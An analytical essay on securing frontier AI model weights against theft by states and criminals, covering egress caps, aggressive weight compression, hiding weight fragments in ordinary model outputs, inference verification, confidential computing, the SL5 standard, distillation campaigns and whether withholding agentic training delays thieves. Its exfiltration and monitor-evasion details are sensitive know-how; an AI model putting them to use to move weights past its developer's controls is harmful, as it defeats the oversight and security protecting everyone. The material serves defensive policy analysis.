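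According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company had "preliminary" caps in May 2025 on how fast data could leave its systems. It expected to lower them to the point where a thief would have great difficulty removing the weights before anyone noticed. It also found that setting the caps forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect intruders. But Anthropic aimed these controls mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

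### How far a thief can shrink the file

The transfer would take 200 days if the thief sent the file at full size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studied how much smaller he could make it. Developers also compress models, but they want to use the result immediately, and prior work had kept models accurate only up to about fourfold compression. A thief can compress the model further because he can repair the damage later with more training in his own data centre.

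In this scenario, the thief controls the server that runs the model and can read the weights, but cannot physically remove a drive. The developer limits outgoing bandwidth to what users need and inspects the traffic, so the thief must hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers to accounts he controls. Each day, the developer has a fixed chance of noticing, and the theft fails if that happens before the last piece has left.

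The best evidence comes from a small open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues reduced it from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then repaired it with roughly 0.01% as much text as its makers had used in pretraining. Its score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. They call this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is nearer 14. Applied to the 200-day example, their range of 16-fold to 100-fold gives these figures:

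| | Full size (2 TB) | 16-fold (125 GB) | 100-fold (20 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes | under 3 minutes |
| Time under a cap of 10 GB a day | 200 days | 12.5 days | 2 days |
| Daily cap that would restore the 200 days | 10 GB | 625 MB | 100 MB |

At 12.5 days, the cap no longer protects the developer in the nine-month example, because the thief keeps more than two and a half of his three months.

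The 100-fold figure is much less certain than the 16-fold one. It rests partly on how closely compressed weights matched the originals in larger models, including one with 70 billion parameters that the team did not fully test after compression. A model with seven billion parameters lost 22 points on the knowledge test at about tenfold compression, though it had received only a twentieth of the repair training. The tests covered only short answers and text prediction, and the same damage may matter more for an agent that has to get hundreds of steps right. Still, a developer setting a cap would be unwise to count on this damage, since a state can do far more repair training than a few academics.

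Brown and colleagues also estimated how long a theft would take from a service like ChatGPT. The number of days is

T = (size of the compressed file) ÷ (data per account per day × number of accounts × share of the data that can hide something),

and the chance of finishing unnoticed is (1 − p)^T, where *p* is the daily chance of detection. They assumed a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, up to 200,000 accounts under the thief's control, and a tenth of the data available for hiding. If each account receives ten pages of text a day, the full-size file takes 6,000 days, and 32-fold compression shortens this to 188. If each account also receives one picture a day, the time falls from 118 days to less than four. Much therefore depends on whether the servers that hold the weights also send out pictures and sound.

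The assumed detection rate matters as much as the compression. Brown and colleagues set *p* at 0.1% a day because they think a thief would adjust his activity to keep it low. At that rate, the 188-day theft succeeds 83% of the time. If the developer's monitoring raised *p* to 1%, the theft would succeed only 15% of the time.

The team tried three defences. The first was to train a model so that its weights were 3–10% harder to compress, which would add about a day to the 12.5 days. The second regularly rearranges the weights without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. An attacker could undo this with little effort for a single layer, though doing it for a whole model looked much harder. The team preferred the third, a watermark hidden in the weights that records where and when each copy was made. It takes a tenth of a second to compute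 and survived a short round of further training, but nobody on the team tried to remove it on purpose. The watermark would help to identify a stolen model that turned up in public, but not one that an intelligence service kept in its own data centre, where nobody else could check for it.

### How low a cap can go

A developer cannot set the cap on outgoing data below what its customers need. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Text compression can help secure model weights*, estimate that OpenAI sends out about one terabyte of text a day and that a leading model takes up about the same amount of space. With no other defence, a cap high enough for a service of that size would let a thief send out the whole model in about a day.

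One reader of *Text compression can help secure model weights* pointed out that a thief who used all the outbound traffic the cap allows would leave every customer without an answer, which somebody would notice. To stay hidden, he might have to use only 1% of the traffic, so a theft that would have taken one day would take 100. But he doesn't need to stay hidden if he can get the whole file out before the developer works out what is happening and stops the transfer. The cap is meant to give the people watching the traffic time to act, so its value depends on how quickly they do.

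Rinberg and colleagues propose tightening the caps by compressing text before it leaves the data centre. With a language model adapted to the subject, they reduced chat answers to about 9% of their original size without losing a word, so a theft that would have taken one day would take 11. When they asked the model to restate its answers to mathematics and programming problems as briefly as possible, the size fell to about 3%, and the same theft would take roughly a month. If the thief can shrink the weights 16-fold, the 11 days fall to 17 hours and the month to two days.

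Checking the model's answers may give more protection. *Inference verification* tests whether an answer is one the model would have given without tampering. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining it with egress limits and a rule that the server sends out only answers to incoming requests. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) reports that such checks quickly caught cruder attempts to smuggle out weights on all four models tested, but some attempts that hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token went undetected for at least 250 answers.

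That leak is very small. Suppose the thief's accounts receive two billion tokens a day, with 0.03 bits hidden in each. At 7.5 MB a day, he would need about 45 years to extract a 125 GB file. He could extract a password almost immediately, so the checks don't protect small secrets, but they could make bulk theft through a public service hopeless as long as he cannot also tamper with them.

Caps are easiest to tighten for a model that only the developer's staff use. At an estimated ten pages per user per day, a cap of 10 GB a day would serve about 330,000 people in conversation. Agents write far more, and Rinberg and colleagues estimate that a team of researchers using them would need around 0.7 GB of output a day, so 14 such teams would reach the cap. That is tight for a large company but probably manageable. Premise 5 is also most plausible for an unreleased model.

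### Protected chips, second signatures and guarded rooms

An egress limit does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, and a thief might tamper with the equipment that enforces the limit. Developers therefore also need other defences around the weights.

*Confidential computing* is meant to protect the weights while the model is running. A developer can encrypt the weights in storage, but the chips have to decrypt them to run the model, and anyone who controls the machine can then read them from memory. With confidential computing, the decrypted weights stay in an area of the hardware that even the machine's administrator cannot read. The hardware can also prove which program it is running before the developer sends it the decryption key. This should stop a thief who has taken over the rest of the computer, or a dishonest employee of the cloud company that owns it.

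Confidential computing does not yet stop a state from stealing weights. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a separate processor for part of this protection, and that commercial chipmakers do not promise to resist physical attacks. A thief might also get the weights out by combining operations that are each permitted. As of July 2026, Gekker and colleagues reported that Microsoft was working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing to the servers that handle customer requests. They described the gap between demonstrations and working systems as substantial, and most of the effort did not cover training.

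A proposed device called a *secure weight module* would go further by holding the weights and doing all the computing inside a sealed case, with no operating system and only a few permitted commands. Banks and websites already keep cryptographic keys in sealed devices, but those contain fairly simple circuits, while a secure weight module would need the equivalent of a full AI chip. Gekker and colleagues think it is probably several years from production, and they cite estimates of 18 months to four years for casing that could resist attack by a state. Even a perfect module would not prevent distillation, because it would still release the model's answers.

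Requiring several people to approve access protects against a single traitor. In 2025, Anthropic already required two people to authorise access to weights. Suppose 50 employees can each release a model, and a foreign service has a 1% chance of turning each one. The chance that it turns at least one is about 40%. If a release requires two of them, the chance that it turns enough people falls to 9%. If the developer also cuts the number of such employees to ten, it falls to 0.4%. These figures assume that each employee's loyalty is independent of the others'. That is optimistic, because a service that has recruited one employee can ask him whom to approach next.

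The rule requiring two approvals is useless if software lets somebody bypass it, so Thiergart and colleagues want it enforced technically, for instance by splitting a key so that nobody can use it alone. Developers may also be tempted to let an agent give the second approval. Gekker and colleagues warn that two agents trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes and fall for the same tricks, which defeats the purpose of requiring a second approval.

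Guarded rooms keep outsiders away from the equipment and can prevent them from picking up its stray radio signals, but they don't stop employees inside from stealing the weights. Vetting those employees is the weakest part of the protection. Gekker and colleagues say that ordinary commercial checks cover little beyond criminal records and past jobs, and cannot reveal whether an applicant has suspicious contacts with a foreign intelligence service or debts that expose him to blackmail. A government can investigate these and prosecute people who lie about them. Gekker and colleagues suggest that it could run some of these checks on AI researchers without granting formal clearances.

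### The SL5 Standard and its timetable

Thiergart's task force published a first draft of the *SL5 Standard* in March 2026. The draft builds on a catalogue of security controls that the American government already uses, and states what a developer would have to add. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, but their involvement did not commit their companies to adopting the standard.

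The draft describes a network with no outside connections. Inside it are *weight enclaves*, closed-off groups of machines that can read the weights. Each enclave sits in one building and runs only programs that staff have tested and signed, and hardware caps how much data can leave it. A thief would have to get the weights past the cap and then out of the isolated network. The draft lets the developer set the cap and assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave. Given Brown and colleagues' work, developers should plan for the size of the compressed weights.

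This network would be awkward to work in. Researchers could not run ad hoc commands on the machines holding the weights, because every program would first have to be tested and signed. Large files would have to move between sites on encrypted drives, and developers who spread training over several data centres might have to stop doing so. The developer also could not sell access to the agent over the internet from this network, because it would have no outside connections. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company that is close to automating AI research and would gain more from using the model internally than from selling access to it.

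The first version mainly covers the measures that take longest to arrange. A company cannot add shielding and a sealed perimeter to a finished data centre at short notice. Chip makers need years to develop new security features, so a developer has to ask for them while the chip is still being designed. The task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to.

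Others expect it to take longer or to need public money. Gekker and colleagues give a timeline of five years or more. IFP, an American think tank, published a proposal for a national programme lasting two to three years, with pilot sites that would run models but not train them, followed by full-scale facilities costing tens of billions of dollars. Its writers, who helped create RAND's security levels, said no existing facility could both make full use of a leading model and protect it from a state's top-priority operation.

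Agents are improving much faster than anyone can build these facilities. The best agents can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about a hundredfold by the end of 2028, to 4,000 hours, or two years of one person's work. If each doubling takes twice as long, it will reach about ten working weeks. Both figures are extrapolated from well-defined tasks, but even at the slower rate, developers will train several generations of agents worth stealing before the first SL5 facility opens.

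Another problem is that SL5 takes six months to switch on. If a developer discovered only after training that its agent was nine months ahead of everyone else's, the agent would have weaker protection for most of that lead. To avoid this, the developer would have to decide before training whether to switch SL5 on, based on a forecast. IFP's pilot sites might help, because a model that turned out to need stronger protection could be moved there in an emergency.

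### Whether the effort is worth it

Some sceptics think that no company, whatever it does, can keep a file in daily use safe for two years from a state that has made stealing it a top priority. They also expect companies to refuse the measures that matter most, such as complete isolation and control of every supplier, and to adopt something weaker under the same name. The draft standard gives them some support, since it lists as an open question whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

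Other sceptics accept that strong protection may be possible but think it would slow a company down too much. Miles Brundage disagrees with them in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, but sets out their argument. Restricting access to a model leaves fewer people to improve it. Writing in early 2025, he thought that no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest rival. If security measures halved a company's speed for a year, it would fall six months behind and lose the lead that the measures were meant to protect.

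Brundage replies that developers don't have to protect everything. A researcher can remember the idea behind a training method and pass it on in a sentence, but nobody can memorise weights that run to a trillion numbers. Brundage suspects that protecting most secrets of the first kind would cost too much. People can do nearly all their work with a model, including most research at the companies themselves, through an interface that never reveals the weights. He would reserve the strictest measures for a few models and have governments help pay to develop those measures.

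He points out that people already protect valuable things that have to stay usable. Nuclear weapons have to be ready at all times, yet nobody has stolen one and used it on New York. The companies that vouch for the identity of websites routinely guard cryptographic keys whose theft could cost billions. Neither case closely matches that of model weights. A thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, so the theft could go unnoticed, while an army would notice a missing warhead. Companies can lock their most valuable keys in a vault for much of the time, but thousands of chips have to read the weights around the clock.

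Brundage's argument about access is much stronger than these comparisons, and it still holds even though weights compress well. Compression means that developers need tighter caps and better monitoring, but customers still don't need the weights. His reply to the worry about cost also seems right for a model used mainly inside the company, where slower research on one system may be acceptable. The reply is less convincing for an agent sold to millions of people, because outgoing traffic on that scale leaves room to hide a theft and the SL5 network cannot serve them.

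The sceptics are probably right about the next two years. A developer that trains a leading agent in 2027 will have caps, partly protected chips and a rule requiring two signatures. These should make theft slower and riskier but would not reliably stop a state's best operation. Brundage wants stealing the weights to cost much more than recreating them, a more modest aim than perfect secrecy. How hard that aim is to achieve depends on how cheaply a state could get a comparable agent without stealing one.

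## Other ways for a thief to get an autonomous agent

Suppose a developer accepts the theft argument and leaves agentic training out of its next model, and an intelligence service then steals the weights. The stolen model can explain the rounding fault in the billing program if somebody shows it the right function, but it soon loses track of the task if left to work alone on half a million lines of code. According to premise 5, leaving out agentic training helps because the service now needs significant time to get comparable autonomy. The service has several ways to get it, and the quickest one determines how long the delay lasts.

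### Training the stolen model

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, gave an early idea of what the missing training might cost. It estimated the cost of the computing that turned its base model into R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, at $294,000. The base model had cost roughly $6 million, so the extra training added about 5%. Both figures assume rented chips and leave out salaries and failed experiments. R1 also learned to reason through problems in mathematics and programming, which is less demanding than learning to work for hours with tools.

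Developers later put a larger share of their computing into post-training. DeepSeek reported that post-training for V3.2, its December 2025 model, used more than 10% as much computing as pretraining. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that reinforcement learning had taken about as much computing as pretraining. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, puts the cost of a leading training run at hundreds of millions of dollars. If pretraining the stolen model cost $300 million, the training its developer left out would cost $15 million at a ratio of 5%, $30 million at 10% and $300 million at 100%.

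A thief can get a useful agent for much less than the highest of these. Take the trillion-parameter model and the eight-chip server from the earlier arithmetic, and suppose the service sets 20,000 tasks, lets the model try each one 64 times, and allows 100,000 tokens per attempt. That makes 128 billion tokens. A server that runs 20 sessions at 38 tokens a second each would need a little over five years to produce them, which costs about $1.1 million in rent, and 500 servers would need four days. Adjusting the weights takes roughly six operations per weight for every token, or

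6 × 10^12 × 1.28 × 10^11 ≈ 7.7 × 10^23

operations. On chips running at 40% of their nominal speed, this costs another $1.6 million. Ten such runs, most of them failures, would cost less than $30 million.

Training needs more machines than running the model. A common training method keeps about 16 bytes in memory for every weight, while running the model takes one or two, so the service needs at least 15 of these servers to start training. A gang with a single server could train only a small add-on to the model, which needs less memory but usually teaches the model less.

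More chips also don't shorten every part of training. Reinforcement learning runs in rounds, and each round needs the results of the one before. With 500 rounds, the waiting alone takes three weeks if each attempt lasts an hour, and five and a half months if each lasts eight hours. These are not firm minimums, because engineers can overlap the rounds, or train on shorter tasks and hope that the habits carry over to longer ones. But an agent meant for very long jobs will probably take months to train, even for a thief with plenty of money.

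The service also needs training tasks. Each one requires a closed environment that the software can reset thousands of times and a check that the model can't easily cheat. DeepSeek used more than 1,800 environments for V3.2. American companies such as Scale AI and Mechanize sell this kind of material, and CNAS thinks the equivalent industry in China is relatively underdeveloped. This would hold back a Chinese service that wanted an agent for general office work. It matters less if the service wants an agent that breaks into networks. A copy of a telephone company's network makes a good exercise, and the service has presumably built such copies to train its own staff. Success is also easy to check, because the model either gets in or doesn't.

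Expertise is harder to judge. Much of the software is free. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, published a reinforcement learning program called VeRL in 2024 and has since extended it to agents. Yet even ByteDance, with plenty of engineers and money, remained clearly behind OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026, said Zhu Wenjia, who is responsible for post-training its large models, according to IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏* (2026). Part of ByteDance's difficulty is in pretraining, though, which the thief can skip because the stolen weights are already pretrained.

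The thief can also train the stolen model with a published agent as its teacher. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) describes a method in which the student model makes its own attempts and the teacher grades every token. This uses computing power much more efficiently than ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model may work for an hour and learn only whether it succeeded. The method needs the teacher's probabilities for each token, which anyone who downloads an open-weight agent can compute. The stolen model should therefore match the best open agents fairly quickly, but the thief would need to run reinforcement learning to surpass them.

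Withholding agent training may also fail to keep agent skills out of a model. CNAS points out that developers feed what one model gained in post-training into the pretraining of the next. A developer that trained an agent last year but decides not to this year would have to keep the old agent's transcripts out of the new model's data, along with all the transcripts that other people's agents have left on the internet. Otherwise, the thief gets a model that already has some of the skills of an agent.

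The missing training would probably cost a state with a competent AI team tens of millions of dollars and take perhaps two to six months. A government that will spend $10 million on an ordinary break-in can afford that. The time estimate is much less certain, because nobody outside the leading developers has trained an agent as good as theirs. When OpenAI's specialists gave gpt-oss further training, it remained weaker than o3, but they started with a weaker model than this thief has. A criminal group could fund a modest training run with a couple of large ransoms, but would struggle to find people who could carry it out.

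### Waiting for somebody to publish one

Criminals can more easily wait for open-weight models to catch up than steal a closed model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones.

METR's results give a rough idea of what four months means for agents. If the best closed agents can finish tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, and the length of the tasks doubles every 3.6 months, then open agents should manage tasks of about

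40 × 2^(−4/3.6) ≈ 19 hours,

or a little over two working days. If open models are really eight months behind at this kind of work, the figure falls to about nine hours. Either would be enough for a good deal of crime.

The lag may be longer for agents than for models in general. According to CNAS, Chinese models, many of them open-weight, come closer to American ones on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real programs, than on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. The problems in SWE-bench Verified have been public for years, so some models may have been trained on them. A model that does well on familiar repairs could still fail at a long, unfamiliar task, and an intelligence service's intrusion is likely to be unfamiliar.

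The four-month figure also depends on companies' choices. DeepSeek or Moonshot could stop publishing its weights. More importantly, the companies that publish open models learn from the leaders, and they would have to work out much more for themselves if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all stopped training agents. The figure was measured while the leaders were selling agents to everyone, so it understates the delay that joint withholding would cause. It is a better guide to what happens if one developer withholds alone.

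### Learning from the agent's answers

Followers learn a lot through distillation, which uses one model (the teacher) to help train another (the student). In the simplest version, somebody opens an account, gives the agent work, and trains the student on its output. CNAS lists other uses for the teacher, such as cleaning training data and grading the student's work. Grading is particularly useful for training agents, because only a very capable model can judge whether an agent has, for example, translated a large program into another programming language without breaking anything.

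Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, that these exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. CNAS adds that even a third of this exceeds the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples used to train R1 "by orders of magnitude", but a third is 8 to 21 times as much, which is closer to one order of magnitude.

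By the summer the campaigns had grown. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), a later threat report from Anthropic named seven Chinese laboratories and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, with a peak of almost three million a day. Alibaba's operators allegedly added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude reveal its reasoning before it answered, then used the results to train the Qwen models. At Lambert's rate per exchange, 151 million exchanges would be 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens.

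In September the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory about such campaigns. According to MeriTalk, the agencies named six companies and judged that the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing. CyberScoop reports that the agencies also described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

The accused dispute this or say nothing. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, and the Chinese embassy called a similar White House accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. According to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that distillation is a standard technique and that they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property. The officials are right that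 distillation is standard, since American developers routinely distil their own models.

The public evidence about particular companies is also thin. OpenAI announced on 30 September that it had broken up a campaign that began in early July, and linked a central part of it to people associated with Moonshot. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. Later reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra for their newest models come from anonymous sources, and IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that nobody has published the server logs or training data that would settle the matter. The companies making the accusations also compete with the ones they accuse. Still, two companies and three government agencies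 describe much the same behaviour, so it is fairly safe to believe that somebody is collecting answers on this scale.

It is less certain whether the answers made the models much better. CNAS argues that well-run companies in a cutthroat market wouldn't go to this trouble if it weren't worthwhile. It admits that measuring the effect properly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and that no outsider has the model, the data or the money. Zhu said more directly that adding a few trillion tokens of good distilled data in post-training quickly and greatly improves a model, and that distillation is the easiest choice for a company that wants a strong model within months. He was explaining why ByteDance refuses to do it, so he had some reason to make his rivals' success look easy, but little reason to exaggerate how well the technique works.

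### Does hiding the reasoning help?

Developers have concentrated on hiding the model's reasoning, the private working it produces before answering. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) claims, on early evidence, that the company has cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, describes tests in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request. They succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. An attacker who needed about two tries for each success would now need about 500, and each failure gives monitors another chance to notice the attack.

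These are large improvements, if the companies have measured them correctly, but distillers were collecting a very large number of tokens to begin with. One per cent of the lower estimate for Alibaba is 14 billion tokens, more than twice as many as in the worked examples behind R1. Distillers can also switch to another company's models. Anonymous sources told the press that Anthropic's measures had pushed the Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI, whose defences they found looser at the time.

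A thief may not need a model's hidden reasoning to copy its skills. OpenAI trained two copies of a student model on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy saw the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other saw what an ordinary customer sees, including summaries of the reasoning. The first copy usually did better at first. After further training, it stayed ahead only when both could use the largest amount of computing tested, and the other copy did better with less computing, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the spread of hacking skills. That may be true against a state, which can afford the most computing, but the result suggests that it would help little against anyone else.

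An experiment on agents gave a similar result. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained small models to imitate a stronger agent's actions without its private reasoning. The student had 4 billion parameters, and the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which they used as ordinary customers. Training on the teacher's visible outputs and the summaries that OpenAI provides raised the student's success rate from 7% to 48% on AppWorld, a test of jobs in simulated everyday apps, and from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified.

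This matters for premise 5 because the students learned to keep working through a long job, which is the ability a cautious developer would withhold. They needed only a record of another agent's actions to learn it. However, the students were tiny, and scoring 28% on SWE-bench Verified is far from doing a week of skilled work. A large stolen model would presumably learn more from the same records, but nobody has shown how much more.

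### What the answers leave out

A distilled agent is worth less to a thief than a stolen one. Copying the weights gives the thief everything the model can do, including things nobody has thought to ask for. A distiller gets only the skills he asked about, to the extent that his own model can absorb them. According to the Reuters investigation, distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the gains depend partly on how many answers the distiller collects and how much computing he has for training. In Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House's Michael Kratsios said that distilled models "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost. Given these limits, he was sensible to qualify the claim with "appear".

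The ability to do long tasks is probably the hardest to distil. A customer can collect a million short answers cheaply, but a million recordings of an agent working for a day would be very expensive, and the bill would look unusual. CNAS expects a teacher model's help with grading to have quite different effects on problems that take ten thousand tokens and problems that take ten million.

The distiller also sees only what the agent is willing to do. If the agent refuses to attack a power station, the distiller has no demonstration to copy, whereas a thief with the weights can train the refusal away and then watch the agent attack. According to Infobae, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) first targeted the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, found its defences too strong, and turned to the older Opus 4.6. Refusals are still incomplete protection, because finding a flaw to repair it is much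 the same work as finding one to exploit it. A student model can therefore learn to attack from a teacher model that only defends.

Above all, distillation requires access to the model, so the developer's limits on deployment do apply to the distiller. Requiring a person's approval doesn't help, because the distiller is the customer and will approve everything. But identity checks, caps on each account, hidden reasoning and monitoring all make distillation harder. The agencies' advisory also suggests that a developer who suspects distillation subtly alter the answers to make them less useful for training. If a developer keeps its agent inside the company, outsiders can't distil it. An intelligence service that wanted that agent would have to steal the weights or find out how the developer made it.

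### Stealing the method

The know-how behind an AI system is often easier to steal than the model's weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal it, compared with the 38 that RAND counted for weights. Know-how is hard to protect in large part because it is small and scattered across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Employees also give it away at conferences and over dinner. The experts in the know-how study thought that methods relying on people were highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. In RAND's study of weight theft, by contrast, experts thought even a criminal syndicate was unlikely to get a spy hired.

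The defences that work for weights don't protect the knowledge of how to train agents. A cap of 10 GB a day on outbound data would delay the theft of a two-terabyte model by 200 days, but a 50-kilobyte memo containing that knowledge could be sent in under half a second. The main protection is to divide the knowledge so that few employees know the whole recipe, but researchers dislike this because it stops them from helping one another.

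Such a memo could help a thief a lot. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Someone a year behind who learned all the newer methods at once could therefore reach the same performance with roughly a third of the computing. For agents, the most useful page might be a list of what failed, such as the environments in which models learned to cheat or the training runs that collapsed after three weeks. With that list, a thief might need a few months instead of the year it could take to repeat all those failures.

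A developer that has never trained an agent has no such list to lose, which is a small point in favour of withholding. But the thief can look for it at another company, and researchers who change jobs take much of it with them. A team that works from stolen notes would probably also have a problem similar to Zhu's second objection to distillation, which was that a team that copies answers never acquires a coherent method of its own and can't tell which parts of its own work are good. The team with the notes can reproduce last year's agent but may not know what to change when its own model behaves differently.

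### How many months withholding gains

The rough formula for expected harm counts the months that withholding gains as *L* − *d*, the agent's lead time less the delay before the stolen copy is working. That is too many if the thief can steal the untrained model and add the training himself before a comparable agent appears elsewhere. Let *t* be the number of months the thief needs to add agentic training to the same developer's model, had the developer withheld it. Let *o* be the number of months before the thief could have a comparable agent from anywhere else, whether from published weights, distillation or another developer's servers. If stealing the untrained model takes as long as stealing the agent, the thief gets comparable autonomy after *d* + *t* months or after *o* months, whichever comes first. With the stolen agent he would have had it after *d* months, so withholding gains

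min(d + t, o) − d = min(t, o − d)

months, or nothing if *o* is smaller than *d*. This figure should replace *L* − *d* in the formula. The table applies this to five cases. The four months in the first two rows come from Epoch AI's estimate, and the other inputs are guesses in line with the evidence so far.

| Situation | *d* | *t* | *o* | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on sale, rivals close behind, quick theft | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
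| The same, but egress limits slow the theft | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent kept inside the company, a year ahead of any other | 1 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| The same, but the thief also has the method | 1 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Thief can rob a rival with an equal agent just as quickly | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the third row, the agent is a year ahead of everything else, yet withholding it gains only six months, because a thief who could have stolen the agent can steal the untrained model instead. However far ahead the developer is, the gain can't exceed the time it takes to add the training. That could be longer than six months if the agent depended on a discovery that the thief could neither steal nor repeat, which may be true of the first agents that can do AI research unaided. For anything like the agents of 2026, withholding seems likely to delay a capable state by zero to six months, most likely one to three.

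A criminal group lacks the people to do the training, so *t* hardly matters for it. Its wait depends on how soon a good enough agent is available for anyone to download, which is around four months, or perhaps eight if open models are worse at long jobs than their test scores suggest. But criminals are also much less likely to get the weights, so withholding protects against them mainly where a state or an activist might pass the agent on to them.

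The last row is a problem for any developer considering withholding its agent while others deploy theirs. If three companies have similar agents and similar security, and one withholds its agent, a thief can try another company. Withholding gains time only if the developer is well ahead of the others, the others are better defended, or they withhold too.

Premise 5 is therefore true for some agents, but the "significant time" in it is months at most. Three months is a long time for a service that wants to plant back doors in foreign telephone networks, since planting them takes only days once the service is inside. The owners of those networks could also use that time to look for the same flaws, if somebody has an agent good enough to help them and is willing to lend it.

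## Whether training an agent amounts to releasing it

How much a few months' delay is worth depends on how bad the theft would have been. According to conclusion C, a developer with weak security who trains an agent might as well put the weights on a public website. People who say this can mean any of three things:

1. Training and release are identical in effect. The same people end up with the agent and can do the same things with it.
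2. Training and release are equal in expected harm. They are different events, but after allowing for the chance of theft, training does as much harm on average as publishing would.
3. Training and release call for the same decision. Whatever the exact harm, a developer should plan as if it were about to publish, and train only agents that it would be willing to publish.

The first claim is the strongest, and somebody who rejects it can still hold either of the others.

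Bengio and colleagues come closest to the first claim. They write that stolen weights would pose risks similar to those of open-weight models, potentially without any of the precautions a developer takes before publishing weights. But they describe what would follow a theft, and conclusion C also requires the theft to be close to certain.

In a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Peter Jordan asked why investors had put $40 billion into OpenAI when AI companies' security was so poor, and wondered if it was for the same mysterious reason that people fund open-source models. The puzzle mostly goes away if theft and release are different events. A company that publishes its best model has to compete with everyone who downloads it, whereas a company robbed by a secretive intelligence service keeps its customers. Investors can therefore expect a theft and still expect to make money. Their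 confidence counts against the claim that training an agent amounts to releasing it, but is little evidence of how much a theft would harm everybody else.

### Who gets the agent, and who finds out

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) defines an open model as one whose weights are widely available. A stolen copy held in one ministry's data centre does not meet that definition. The paper traces many of the risks of open models to the developer giving up exclusive control over how people use them. Publication is also certain to give everyone access to the agent, and on the same day, while a theft may fail, and a thief who succeeds still needs time to get the agent working.

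A stolen agent is a serious danger in the hands of a hostile state, though a state is also the recipient most able to manage without the theft. *The inevitable emergence of black market LLM infrastructure*, a forum post, reports the researcher Bommasani's view that states may not be the main concern with open-weight models, because they could probably build their own. He sees a more obvious reason to worry about a lone attacker with few resources and an outdated target. Releasing an agent puts it in that attacker's hands, which a secret theft by someone else does not, and he may not have to remove its refusals himself. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer on biological risks, points out that people already share versions of open models with the refusals removed, so anyone who can download a file can use one skilled person's changes.

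*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) states that users can modify and redistribute a released model without the developer being able to see or influence what they do. A thief has good reasons not to share a stolen agent, because it is an advantage only while rivals lack it and a public copy would reveal the theft to the developer. But an intelligence service that steals a model can also lose it. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely believed to be the NSA's, and within a month one of them had been used in WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world. If three services each hold a stolen agent, and each has a 10% chance of losing it to somebody who publishes it, the chance of at least one leak is about 27%.

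Nobody can recall a model once its weights have been published or stolen. But a developer can delete the weights before anyone steals them, and even after a theft it can still cut off any customer who misuses the agent.

Release also has benefits, and theft brings almost none of them. Tse and colleagues sort the benefits of open weights into four groups: outsiders can check what a model does, researchers can study it, more people can build on it, and power spreads beyond a few rich countries and companies. A secret theft allows no outside scrutiny or public research. If the thief is one of the world's most powerful governments, the theft only adds to the power of a government that already has a lot.

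### How theft can be worse

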